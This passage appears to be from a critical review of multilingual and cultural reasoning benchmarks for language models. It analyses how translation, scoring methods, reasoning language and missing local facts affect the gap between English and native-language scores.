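The scoring method differed between groups as well. Most closed models wrote out an answer, while for open-weight models the team took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. The team then had six small models write out their answers too, and found only small differences except for Llama 3.1 8B. That model had scored 10.8 points lower in the local languages than in English, but scored 7.5 points higher in them when it wrote out its answers. This reversal probably means little, because the check on this model seems to have used a small sample, perhaps 80 questions. The new scores of 38.75% and 46.25% match 31 and 37 right answers out of 80, and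 no number of right answers out of 1,977 rounds to 46.25%. A sample that small cannot show that the two methods agree either.

### Different checks for the English and local texts

Every item began in English and was then translated, so translation errors inflate the measured drop in performance from English to the local language. These errors should be rare, because the annotators were translating into their native language.

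The team then used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to correct spelling and grammar in the English text, because fitting local details into a template can introduce errors such as a wrong tense. They left the local-language text as the annotators had written it. Errors in Amharic, for example, could therefore remain while similar errors in English were likely to be removed, which again inflates the measured gap between English and the local languages.

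In the human check, the three native speakers saw only the local-language version, so they could catch an unclear question in Zulu but not a mistake that occurred only in its English counterpart. The English may also read less naturally, because the annotators were native speakers of the local language.

The size of these biases is unknown. They are probably small for the strongest models, which score almost the same in both languages, unless the biases happen to cancel out. Misspelt words may confuse weaker models more. The team could measure the effect of the proofreading by scoring the models on the uncorrected English text.

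Macaron also includes Egyptian, Moroccan, Tunisian and Yemeni Arabic. People speak these dialects more than they write them, and the dialects have no standard spelling, so the drop in performance attributed to language includes any trouble models have with informal spelling.

### Results by country

Elsetohy and colleagues report that the gaps between English and the local language are largest for lower-resource languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, and for the Arabic dialects. China is the only country where the local language consistently matches English, which they attribute to the Chinese Qwen models in the test. InternLM3 8B, also from China, fits this explanation, as it scored 77.8% on questions about China and 53.0% on those about India.

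The breakdown by country is labeled "local-language accuracy", but its averages match those for English and local-language multiple-choice questions combined, so the table presents them as combined scores. The last column covers ten open-weight models and leaves out DeepSeek V3.1.

| Accuracy, % | All 21 sets of results | Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 78.4 | 97.0 | 65.2 |
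| China | 77.6 | 89.7 | 70.2 |
| Japan | 72.9 | 85.9 | 63.9 |
| Georgia | 62.1 | 90.4 | 45.9 |
| South Africa | 57.2 | 78.5 | 46.2 |
| Ethiopia | 49.3 | 87.5 | 35.5 |

The open-weight models scored 18 points lower on Georgia than on Japan, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.5 points higher, though with about 100 scenarios per country that 4.5-point difference could be chance. If the Georgian questions were simply harder, every model should do worse on them, so the open-weight models' low scores look like a real weakness in the language, the content or both.

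South Africa is a different case, since Gemini 3 Flash also did much worse on its questions than on India's. These questions had the lowest agreement among native speakers, so some may be unclear or have answers that depend on which part of the country a person comes from.

### What the true/false pairs measure

A model can get half of all true/false items right by always answering "true". Elsetohy and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, which counts a scenario as correct only if the model accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. Average accuracy fell from 65.8% to 36.6% under this measure.

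The fall has a simple interpretation. A model that gives the same answer to both statements gets exactly one of them right. Such a pair adds half a point to ordinary accuracy and nothing to paired accuracy, while all other pairs count equally in both. So, provided that the model always answers "true" or "false",

ordinary accuracy − paired accuracy = ½ × share of pairs with the same answer twice.

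This formula gives the last two columns of the table. DeepSeek V3.1 counts as a closed model here, as in an earlier grouping.

| % | Ordinary accuracy | Paired accuracy | Same answer to both | Right when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, thinking | 78.4 | 62.1 | 33 | 92 |
| Other closed | 71.7 | 48.4 | 47 | 91 |
| Open-weight | 56.6 | 18.2 | 77 | 78 |

Random guessing on each statement would give a paired accuracy of 25%, so the open-weight models did worse than chance. This was mainly because they gave the same answer to both statements in about three-quarters of the pairs. When their answers differed, they were right 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

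Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the fall to a bias towards positive answers. That is plausible, but the averages show only that models repeated an answer, not which one. Some statements labelled false may also be partly true. If the false statement in the Chinese example were "Ten liang equal one jin", a model that accepted it would be right about modern China.

For the open-weight models, the team could remove the bias with data it already has. It would compare the probability of "true" for the two statements in each pair and count the pair as correct if the probability is higher for the true statement. A general tendency to answer "true" raises both probabilities, so it has little effect on which is higher.

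The true/false format also understates the effect of switching from English. The 12 open-weight models' scores fall by an average of only 2.4 points on true/false items, compared with 6.8 on multiple-choice questions, because their English true/false scores are already close to chance.

### Why counting questions are the hardest

Mathematical reasoning had the lowest score in 20 of the 21 sets of results, and causal reasoning usually had the highest. The difference is clearest in individual templates:

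| Template, shortened | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| The likely birthplace of someone with a given surname | 92.5 |
| An author associated with a culture's literature | 85.7 |
| Clothes to pack for a place in a given month | 85.4 |
| How many of four foods belong to a category | 42.3 |
| How many holders of a political office meet a condition | 39.6 |
| How many of four materials are not typical of a traditional item | 38.3 |
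| How many of four gifts are suitable for a wedding | 37.5 |
| How many provinces are smaller than a given one | 35.8 |

The five hardest templates are all "how many" questions. Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the model having to recall rare local facts and then compute an exact number. A wrong answer does not show which step failed. Suppose the model must count the suitable gifts for a Chinese wedding among a red envelope of money, a tea set, a clock and white chrysanthemums. The right answer is two, because clocks and white chrysanthemums are associated with death. A model that answers three may have counted correctly but treated the clock as suitable, or it may have judged all four gifts correctly and then miscounted.

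Missing facts alone could account for scores this low. Assume that two of the four gifts are suitable, that a model judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that it never miscounts. Its total is right if it makes no mistakes, or if equal numbers of mistakes in the two directions cancel out. The probability of a right total is

p⁴ + 4p²(1 − p)² + (1 − p)⁴.

| Accuracy on each gift | Accuracy on the total |
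|---|---|
| 95% | 82% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 66% | 40% |

The models' average accuracy on Macaron's true/false statements is 66%. If a model judged each gift with that accuracy and counted perfectly, it would get the total right 40% of the time, which is within the range of scores on the five hardest templates. The calculation is crude, because the true/false statements cover many other topics and the answer options can help a model. But it shows that the low scores alone are not evidence of poor reasoning.

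The result for "Objects and units" also supports this. It is the hardest of the 22 aspects, at 52.9%, and its template about traditional measurements requires only recalling one number, with no calculation. However, the 52.9% is an average that may include harder templates.

The team told models without a thinking mode to answer directly, which could have made counting harder for them. This instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because mathematical reasoning was also the weakest category for nearly all the models that could write out their steps.

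### Telling missing facts from faulty reasoning

One way to find the cause is to ask about each fact separately. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides sub-questions for multi-step questions to show where an answer goes wrong. For the wedding gifts, the researcher would ask four yes-or-no questions and count the yes answers. If the model calls the clock suitable and gives three yes answers, a missing fact explains the error. If all four answers are right but the model answers three to the full question, it combined them incorrectly.

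The researcher can also supply the facts. University of Pennsylvania's *MoNaCo* (2026) contains questions that require evidence from dozens of documents, such as whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have female leaders. A model can answer from memory or with all the documents in the prompt. Human annotators have written out the intermediate steps.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on chains of facts and supplied a table for every fact in the prompt, such as each year's winner of the physics Nobel Prize. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model combined two or three facts perfectly and four facts more than 75% of the time. This is easier than reasoning from memory, because the model can match words in the tables and the prompt already shows which facts matter. A model that scored well on a question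 about counting wedding gifts with the facts supplied might therefore still fail to think of the right facts unprompted.

Crossing this test with language would show where the language gap comes from. The model would answer each counting question from memory and with the facts supplied, in both English and, say, Yoruba. If the gap were 10 points from memory and 2 with the facts supplied, most of it would come from recalling facts in Yoruba. If it stayed at 10, the model would have trouble understanding or combining the facts in Yoruba. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues built tests for a similar purpose in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, where models must combine or add up facts from long texts in different languages. The lists supplied for Macaron should be short, because a table with the areas of 81 Turkish provinces could create its own language gap, like the one Jain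 and colleagues found in puzzles with long lists of rooms and keys.

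## Reasoning problems written by native speakers and translated into English

Macaron's annotators wrote each question in English and then translated it into their own language. Three other benchmarks start with questions in the local language, which a person or a model then translates into English. Both versions have the same local content, so the English score minus the native-language score measures how much using the native language lowers scores on that content. Translation errors here lower the English score, which makes this effect look too small.

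### Maths and cultural questions in MultiNRC

*MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,055 problems written by native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese. The problems cover grammar and usage, wordplay, cultural reasoning, and maths with cultural content. Only the cultural and maths problems, 580 in all, have English versions, because many of the others don't work in translation. In one French riddle, a Norman and a Breton argue about who owns *mon chien Michel* ("my dog Michel"). The riddle has no answer in English because it depends on the French phrase sounding like Mont-Saint-Michel, the island abbey near the border between Normandy and Brittany.

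A Mexican maths problem illustrates how much a solver may need to know. A seller in Tijuana persuades the narrator's mother to buy a fridge priced at "20 milagritos", slang for 20,000 pesos, including value-added tax. She will pay 12 monthly instalments, each equal to the tax in that price, and then get back the tax on everything she has paid. The solver must work out what the fridge costs her in the end.

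1. The tax rate in Tijuana is 8%, half the usual Mexican rate, because the city is on the US border. The price therefore includes 20,000 × 8/108 = 1,481.48 pesos of tax.
2. Twelve instalments of that size come to 17,777.78 pesos.
3. The refund is 8% of this total, or 1,422.22 pesos, which leaves 16,355.56, the reference answer.

The first step treats the price as including tax, but the last step treats the total as a price before tax. A solver who treated both the same way would answer 16,460.91 and be marked wrong.

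Native speakers fluent in English translated the problems, either from scratch or starting from the best of five machine translations. They aimed to preserve each problem's logic rather than its literal wording. The narrator of the fridge problem calls their mother *mi jefa*, literally "my boss". A translator who writes "my mum" and "20,000 pesos" has already done some of the interpretation that the original leaves to the solver.

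| English minus native language, points (average of 14 models) | French | Spanish | Chinese | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths** | 1.0 | 19.1 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| **Cultural reasoning** | −5.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The last column weights each language by its number of problems. All 14 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did better in English on both the Spanish and the Chinese maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained least on the Spanish problems, solving about 42% in either language. OpenAI's o3-pro solved 25% of them in Spanish and 42% in English, so it trailed Gemini because of its weaker Spanish, not because of its arithmetic or knowledge of local facts.

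All 14 models did worse on the French cultural problems in English than in French. But they all answered the same 107 questions, and the average loss was about five questions, so a few clumsy translations could explain it.

Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models recall the facts needed for the maths problems better in English, but that the cultural problems need facts so specific that the models lack them in either language. The scores don't fit this explanation well. In the native languages, the models solved 31% of the cultural problems and only 23% of the maths problems, so they can't have been unusually short of cultural facts.

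Another experiment by the team suggests that the wording of the question matters more than recall. The researchers left the problems in the native language and told the models to reason in English. If English made recall or calculation easier, this instruction should have produced much of the same gain.

| Change in accuracy on maths problems, points | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
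| **Question translated by a person** | 1.0 | 19.1 | 12.5 |
| **Original question, reasoning in English** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Instructing the models to reason in English brought almost no gain. Models such as o3 reason in hidden text before they answer, perhaps in English whatever the instruction, so for them both conditions in the second row may involve reasoning in English. But GPT-4o, which has no hidden reasoning, shows the same pattern. It gained 23.6 points when it received the Spanish problems in English, and nothing when it only reasoned in English. Asking the models to translate the problems themselves lowered the average score across all four categories by about 1 point.

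Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the human translators, who understood the slang and implied meanings and put them into plainer words. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that a correct translation restored most of a small model's score in Swahili. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026), in its review of earlier work, also attributes much of the gap between languages to models misunderstanding the questions.

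The choice of problems may also have inflated the gain. The team kept a problem only if at least three of five models failed it in the native language, and did not filter the English versions this way. A problem with unusually confusing Spanish was therefore more likely to enter the set, and translating it would help even a model equally good at both languages. The five filter models gained 5.2 points from English across both categories, and the other nine gained 5.4. The filter therefore did not penalize those five in particular, but it could still have inflated the gain, because confusing wording would affect every model. Such a filter also lets in problems with debatable answers, like the fridge problem.

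Scale AI keeps a public leaderboard for its *MultiNRC* benchmark. By June 2026 the best score was 65.2%, up from 49.0% for o3-pro. The leaderboard covers only the native-language problems, so it cannot show whether newer models still do better in English.

### Lower scores in English on CulturALL

In *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48% of their 2,610 questions correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English, a drop of 8.08 points. With this many questions, chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the comparison covers only one model in one setting, with web search switched on.

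The questions, in 14 languages, are about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. To answer a Chinese question about flowers in late August, a model has to work out which festival is near and what each flower symbolizes. Native speakers wrote only some of the questions. For others, GPT-4o rewrote items from older benchmarks, or translated posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu into the local language and drafted questions from them. The volunteers responsible for Korean, Japanese and Spanish were Chinese and had studied those languages for eight to ten years. GPT-4o also produced the English versions, which the volunteers checked.

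Lin and colleagues suppose that translation dilutes the cultural context a native language carries. The test's design suggests a more specific explanation, which is that translation removes a strong hint about which country a question concerns. The questions deliberately leave out the country, so a model has to infer it from the language, vocabulary, institutions and other hints. A question about a parking fine is probably about Serbia if it is written in Serbian, but in English it could be about almost anywhere, and a model that knew the Serbian rules perfectly might still get it wrong. Adding "in Serbia" to the English version would show how much of the drop comes from this missing information.

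Web search may explain even more of it:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy in % | Native language | English |
|---|---|---|
| **With web search** | 44.5 | 36.4 |
| **Without web search** | 37.9 | no data |

Search raised Gemini's native-language score by 6.6 points. Its English score with search was slightly lower than its native-language score without search. English questions presumably lead to English web pages, which may have little on Cambodian or Kazakh daily life. Nobody seems to have published Gemini's English score without search, which would help explain why, with search, it scored lower in English than in the native languages. If that score was also about 36%, the drop came mostly from worse search results, but if it was about 30%, the drop had nothing to do with search.

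Errors in GPT-4o's translations would also lower the English score, but the selection of questions should have favoured English. Lin and colleagues tested the drafts on three models and had annotators make the easy ones harder, so, as in MultiNRC, only the native-language versions had to be difficult.

### CulturalRiddles and the hardest communities

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in many more languages. Over six months, 167 native speakers wrote 6,191 riddles for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. At least one other native speaker checked each riddle. A riddle from Germany asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The solver has to read the date in the German order, as 9 November, and recall that Germans call this day the *Schicksalstag*, or day of fate.

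Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79% of the riddles and GPT-5.5 solved 76%. But no model solved more than 22% in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or in Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. To find out how much of this difficulty comes from language, the team gave five models the English versions of riddles from five of the communities whose riddles were hardest. It left out 41 translations that contained the answer, such as one that began "I am the art of making pottery" when the answer was "pottery", and used the remaining 458.

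Average accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%, a gain of 10.3 points (95% interval 7.6 to 13.0). It rose by 14 to 18 points on the riddles in Buginese, Lumasaba and Yoruba, and by about 6 on those in Mongondow. Accuracy on the Sudanese Arabic riddles did not measurably improve, perhaps because the models already read Arabic fairly well.

The same five models solve about 69% of the riddles from communities whose languages are common on the web. Translating the riddles into English therefore closed 10 points of a 47-point gap, or about a fifth. The rest of the gap does not necessarily reflect missing cultural knowledge, because the 69% comes from different riddles, which may be easier, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that translation can change the clues. They also picked communities with very low scores, which translation could raise much more than it could lower. Nobody has run the same test on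 the German or Japanese riddles, where English might well lower the score.

The scoring may favour English slightly. Native speakers judged many of the answers to the original problems, while the team scored the English answers using exact matches and two language models as judges. In a separate check, these judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers and 6.9% of the GPT-5.5 answers that native speakers had rejected. Similar error rates here could add around 4 points to the English scores of those two models. The judges also tend to reject unusual but valid answers, which would lower the English scores.

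### Gains and losses in the same translation

| Questions | Native-language accuracy, % | English minus native, points | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiNRC, maths** | 23 | 11.8 | native speakers |
| **MultiNRC, cultural** | 31 | 0.1 | native speakers |
| **CulturALL** | 44 | −8.1 | GPT-4o |
| **CulturalRiddles, five communities** | 22 | 10.3 | riddle writers |

These results are compatible, because translation can help a model on some questions and hurt it on others. Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 questions in Yoruba and would solve 15 of them in English, but the translation removes a necessary clue from five others it had solved. Its score then rises by 10 points. In a language the model reads well, translation might let it solve only two more questions and make it miss ten it had solved, so its score falls by 8 points. The first case resembles the riddles from the hardest communities,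 and the second may resemble CulturALL.

The prompt also affects how much information a translation removes. The standard prompt in CulturalRiddles names the community and the topic. If Nguyen and colleagues kept those details in the English test, the prompt still identified a riddle as Sudanese or Nigerian, whereas in CulturALL Gemini had to guess the country.

Both effects can occur in a single question. In a French problem from MultiNRC, someone leaves home with four green banknotes and a silver coin with a golden rim, and returns with only 200. The green notes are 100-euro notes and the coin is worth 1 euro, so the loss is 201 euros. The translation removes a clue to the currency, because the English version mentions neither France nor euros, and an American might well think of green dollar bills. In the one attempt that the team recorded, o3 still used euros and answered correctly in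 English, but in French it counted the coin as 2 euros.

Many changes of this kind may cancel out in an average near zero. Of the MultiNRC problems that a model solved in at least one language, it solved only 35% in both, averaged over the 14 models. Some of these differences would also have appeared between two attempts in the same language, but the team ran each version only once and so could not measure how many.

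A drop in English is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons better in the native language. The riddle about *mon chien Michel* would defeat a perfectly bilingual person in English, because the pun is gone. If bilingual people lose as many points as the model does, the fault lies with the translation. A cheaper check is to translate the English version back into the native language and test the model again:

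- original score − back-translated score = loss from the two translations
- back-translated score − English score = advantage of the native language

Suppose a model scores 44% on the original questions, 37% on the back-translated ones and 36% in English. Almost all of the drop from the original to English would come from damage to the questions. Back-translation adds its own errors, so this check exaggerates the loss from the translation into English. Every version should also name the country. Otherwise the back-translated question regains a hint that the English one lacks, which makes the advantage of the native language look larger than it is.

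The same caution applies when scores rise after translation. Models did better on MultiNRC's maths problems in English, the opposite of the native-language advantage that Hupkes and Bogoychev tested for on factual questions. But a translator who explains slang also gives the model extra information, so the change of language may not account for the whole gain.

### The language of the model's own reasoning

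None of these comparisons controls the language in which the model reasons. A model may read a question in Swahili, reason in English and answer in Swahili. Adding the language of reasoning as a third factor turns the four cells of language and content into eight.

In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) controlled the language of the model's reasoning by writing its first words, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish. The model then usually continues in that language. They tested four open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 maths problems that they had translated with Google Translate.

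| Average accuracy on maths, % | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question in this language, reasoning in English** | 87.7 | 88.0 | 84.9 | 57.4 |
| **Question and reasoning in this language** | 85.9 | 72.5 | 66.3 | 25.9 |

Reasoning in English more than doubled the score on the Swahili questions. With English reasoning for both languages, the Swahili score was still 31 points below the Spanish score. The remaining gap comes from the questions, because either the models read Swahili poorly or Google translated the questions poorly. A test that changed the question language and the reasoning language together would have combined these effects into one large gap.

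Stronger models depend less on the language of reasoning. QwQ-32B scored 1 point higher on the Spanish questions when it reasoned in Spanish, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33 points lower. This helps explain why the larger models in MultiNRC did no better on Spanish maths when instructed to reason in English.

Tam and colleagues also conclude that reasoning in the local language improves performance on cultural tasks, and later papers such as *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cite them for this claim. Their evidence is slight. They highlight average gains of 1.0 point for southern Europe and 2.9 for Oceania on CulturalBench-Hard, a test of cultural knowledge. For each country they used the most widely spoken language, which in Australia and New Zealand is English. If those two countries make up the Oceania group, the larger gain did not come from reasoning in a language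 other than English.

Other results are mixed on whether reasoning in the native language helps. *x1* (2026) reports that larger models narrow the language gap in maths but still recall knowledge about a culture better when they reason in its language. In *MET* (2026), Qwen3-4B lost an average of 2.2 points on moral questions when the researchers forced it to reason in the native language without training it to do so.

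### Moral verdicts in English and Chinese

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* tests all eight combinations of dilemma source, story language and reasoning language, but it records verdicts instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. Nine models judged whether the narrator was at fault in 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset. The researchers varied the language of the story and told the models which language to reason in.

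| Average shift in the share of "at fault" verdicts, points | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the reasoning language** | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| **Changing the story language** | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The reasoning language had about twice the effect of the story language, and this ratio was almost the same for the Reddit and Chinese dilemmas. Yet changing the story language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did on the Reddit dilemmas, and more on the Chinese ones. More of the story-language reversals cancelled each other out, whereas reasoning in Chinese tended to make the models more lenient.

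Instructions also control the reasoning language less reliably than the opening words Tam and colleagues used. Nearly all the models reasoned in Chinese when told to, but compliance with the instruction to reason in English ranged from 0 to 97%. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, so the models may have been more lenient in Chinese because they reasoned less.

### A model trained to reason in Japanese

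A model may reason badly in Japanese because it has had little training in doing so. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, therefore trained a model to reason in Japanese. The training started from Swallow, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 further trained on Japanese text, and rewarded correct answers reached in Japanese. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, reasons in Japanese even when the question is in English.

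Jinnai then compared two sets of everyday moral judgments, both in Japanese. Japanese people wrote one set, and the other is a language model's translation of judgments from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The two sets fill the target-language row of the table of language and content.

| Accuracy, % | Written in Japanese | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 70.8 | 72.9 |
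| **Swallow** | 88.3 | 75.9 |
| **CAT-Thinking** | 86.7 | 72.2 |

If reasoning in Japanese helped with Japanese content, CAT-Thinking should have beaten Swallow on the first set. Instead, it scored 1.6 points lower there and 3.7 points lower on the translated set. Jinnai takes the two losses as a sign that training on maths and code had weakened the model's social judgment in general, which seems the most likely explanation. The smaller loss on Japanese content is weak evidence that reasoning in Japanese helped, because Swallow's score on that set is already high and the two losses are nearly equal in log-odds.

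The comparison doesn't isolate the language of reasoning, because CAT-Thinking's training also differed from Swallow's. Swallow also doesn't always reason in English. On three Japanese versions of maths, coding and science tests, 53% to 73% of its reasoning contained at least some Japanese.

The much larger difference in the table is between Qwen3-8B and Swallow, which scored 17.5 points higher on the Japanese judgments but only 3.0 points higher on the translated ones. Unless Swallow's training data included the test questions or very similar ones, learning from Japanese text improved its judgment of Japanese situations far more than reasoning in Japanese improved CAT-Thinking's.

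## Local knowledge questions asked in two languages

A model can reason well and still fail a culture-dependent question, such as the one about the fridge from Tijuana, because it doesn't recall the facts. Small differences in recall grow when a problem needs several facts. If a model recalls each of three facts 90% of the time in Spanish and 80% in English, it will recall all three 73% of the time in Spanish but only 51% in English. Tests of single facts therefore help to explain scores on reasoning problems.

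Missing facts can lower a model's score by many points even when the language stays the same. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test with text and images, the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B scored 13.4 points lower on questions about specifically Korean matters than on the rest, after adjustment for subject.

### Five languages crossed with five countries

*GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) was an early study that crossed language with country. It used fill-in-the-blank sentences about customs that differ between countries, such as the colour of a wedding dress. The sentences covered the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, each in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili, which makes 25 combinations. Eleven small language models, all much weaker than today's, chose the missing word from a list. To keep a model from picking the most common word, the researchers subtracted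 from each word's score the score it received when the sentence named no country.

The researchers expected a country's own language to work best, but another language worked best for four of the five countries. They suggest this is due to reporting bias, since people rarely write down what everyone around them knows. For example, an Indian writer has little reason to mention which side of the car the driver sits on.

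The evidence for this is weak. Each cell has only 25 distinct sentences, in five wordings each, and most scores were between 30% and 40%, not far above guessing. The native language gave the highest score in about a fifth of the 55 combinations of model and country, which is what picking one of the five languages at random would give. All 11 models answered questions about the United States best in Persian, which is too regular to be chance. They are unlikely to know American culture best in Persian, so something in the Persian sentences or word lists probably favoured the American answers. To support the idea of reporting bias, the researchers counted sentences in Wikipedia that mention China, rice and staple food together. They found 25 in English and three in Chinese, but the English Wikipedia was 7.6 times as large, so the rates are almost equal.

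### Everyday questions in a complete table

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, turned native speakers' questions about everyday life into 500 templates, such as one about common snacks for preschool children, and used each template to ask about 16 countries and regions. Five local people answered each question in their own language, and a model's short answer counts as right if it matches any of theirs. On average, the 16 models tested scored 79% on the United States in English and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Models did better in the local language for countries such as Spain and China, but better in English for places whose languages have less text online, such as Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and West Java.

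BLEnD asks about China in both Chinese and English but about the United States only in English. Ying and colleagues filled the missing cell for six languages: Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Persian and Sundanese, the language of West Java. They call the result the Dual Evaluation Framework. Its cells for Chinese come from these sources:

| | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
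| **English** | BLEnD's questions and answers | BLEnD's questions, with English translations of the Chinese answers |
| **Chinese** | GPT-4o's translations of the questions and answers | Native speakers' translations of the questions, with the original Chinese answers |

Each cell has 500 questions. The six tables share their top left cell, so there are 19 cells and 9,500 questions, of which GPT-4o translated 3,000. Four computational linguists rated a sample of 100 translations and gave 97.8% of them full marks, but the sample included only about 17 translations per language.

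Ying and colleagues tested eight models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian than in English. On questions about Iran, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English, which Ying and colleagues attribute partly to models such as Bloomz-7B that had little or no training in Persian. On questions about the United States, the models scored highest in English. The researchers base what they call "Cultural-Linguistic Synergy" on these results.

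The eight models also did better on American content when the language was held constant. In Spanish, they averaged 72.9% on questions about the United States and 68.1% on questions about Spain. The difference was only about 1 point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o but 15.6 points for Llama 3 8B. Translation errors can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o had translated the American questions into Spanish and any errors would have lowered the scores on those questions. The scoring might explain it, because when a country's five annotators disagree, more answers count as correct and the questions become easier.

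### Scoring answers in two languages

Scoring may also account for part of the synergy. In the two cells where language and country don't match, the list of acceptable answers is a translation. Suppose Chinese annotators name *tanghulu*, a snack of sugared fruit on a stick, and the English list has only "candied hawthorn". A model that answers "tanghulu" in English would be marked wrong. Such scoring errors would give the matching language an advantage even if the model knew the same facts in both languages.

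Scoring errors can also hide an advantage. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, a competition based on an extended BLEnD, one team checked its own system in Persian (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026). Human judges rated the system 18 points higher than the automatic scorer did, because Persian words take many forms. If the scorer missed only a few more correct answers in Persian than in English, the true effect for Iran in the Dual Evaluation Framework would be positive.

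Some systems in the competition had perfect scores on the old questions about China, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models on BLEnD, which has been public since 2024. They therefore based their main results on new answers from other places. Thirteen of these places have scores in both English and a local language, and the table shows eight of them.

| Local language minus English, points | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 |
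|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| France | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Sweden | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Ecuador | −8.0 | 3.6 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | −8.8 | −9.6 |
| Morocco | −12.2 | −7.2 |
| Ireland (Irish) | −19.0 | −27.4 |

For GPT-4.1, the local language was better in eight of the 13 places but 0.3 points worse on average. Synergy is therefore not a general rule, and it appears mostly in languages with a lot of text online, as in the original BLEnD. Ireland is a special case because most Irish people live their daily lives in English, so English matches the culture at least as well as Irish does. Ecuador doesn't fit the pattern, since GPT-4.1 reads Spanish well and Qwen3 did better in Spanish.

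### Neurons that respond in one language

Ying and colleagues looked for the cause of the synergy inside two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A neuron here is one unit in the layers where, according to earlier studies, models store facts. For each answer, the researchers recorded the five most active neurons in every layer. They then calculated what share of the neurons recorded for a question in Chinese were absent when the model answered the same question in English:

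share = (neurons recorded in Chinese but not in English) / (all neurons recorded in Chinese)

If the model uses 160 neurons for the Chinese question and 64 of them are also used for the English one, the share used only for Chinese is 96/160, or 60%. The researchers compared this share, on average, between questions about China and questions about the United States, and did the same for the other languages. In general, the share was higher for local content where a model showed synergy, as Llama did in Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean, and lower where it showed none, as both models did in Sundanese. Spanish was an exception, which the researchers attributed to its similarity to English.

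They conclude that the specialized neurons give the model access to knowledge it can't fully reach in English. But the pattern is only a correlation, and the causation could be reversed. Where there is synergy, the model more often answers correctly in Chinese and wrongly in English. The two answers contain different words, which would activate different neurons whatever caused the mistake.

In an experiment with another purpose, the team disabled the most active neurons. This lowered Llama's score on American questions in English but hardly affected its score on a general science test. The result suggests that these neurons matter for the answers, but not that the language-specific ones among them cause the synergy. A researcher could test that by disabling only the neurons specific to Chinese. If the explanation is right, the advantage of Chinese on questions about China should disappear,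 while scores on the same questions in English should stay the same.

The prompts also differed in their instructions, since the Korean prompt for this analysis told the model to act as a South Korean explaining the country's culture to foreigners and the English prompt had no such role. This difference could affect which neurons respond, especially when the question is about the United States.

### Local facts from Wikipedia in 31 languages

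BLEnD covers habits that people may never write down, while Hupkes and Bogoychev's *MultiLoKo* uses facts with a written source. For each of 31 languages, they started from the most visited Wikipedia pages in that language and kept topics with little international recognition, such as a singer whom only Swedes know. Native speakers then wrote 500 short-answer questions per language. Translators put all the non-English questions into English and the English questions into the other 30 languages, and Google Translate did the same for comparison.

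This fills all four cells for each language. Two measures summarize them, in the same notation as before, so that TL is the accuracy in the target language on local content:

- mother tongue effect = TL − EL, the gain from asking local questions in their own language instead of English
- locality effect = the difference between TL and TO, the scores in the target language on local questions and on translated English ones

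The mother tongue effect is the language cost on localized content with its sign reversed. The locality effect corresponds to the content cost, but Hupkes and Bogoychev define its sign inconsistently. A positive value means higher scores on the translated English questions in one passage, but higher scores on the local questions in a summary table and a figure caption, so the direction of the values below is uncertain.

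| Model | Average score, % | Mother tongue effect, points | Locality effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 6.1 ± 1.9 | 0.4 ± 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 6.4 ± 1.7 | 0.6 ± 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 3.1 ± 2.0 | 0.4 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Chat | 27.7 | 4.0 ± 2.2 | −1.1 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9 | 2.7 ± 1.7 | −0.3 ± 3.1 |
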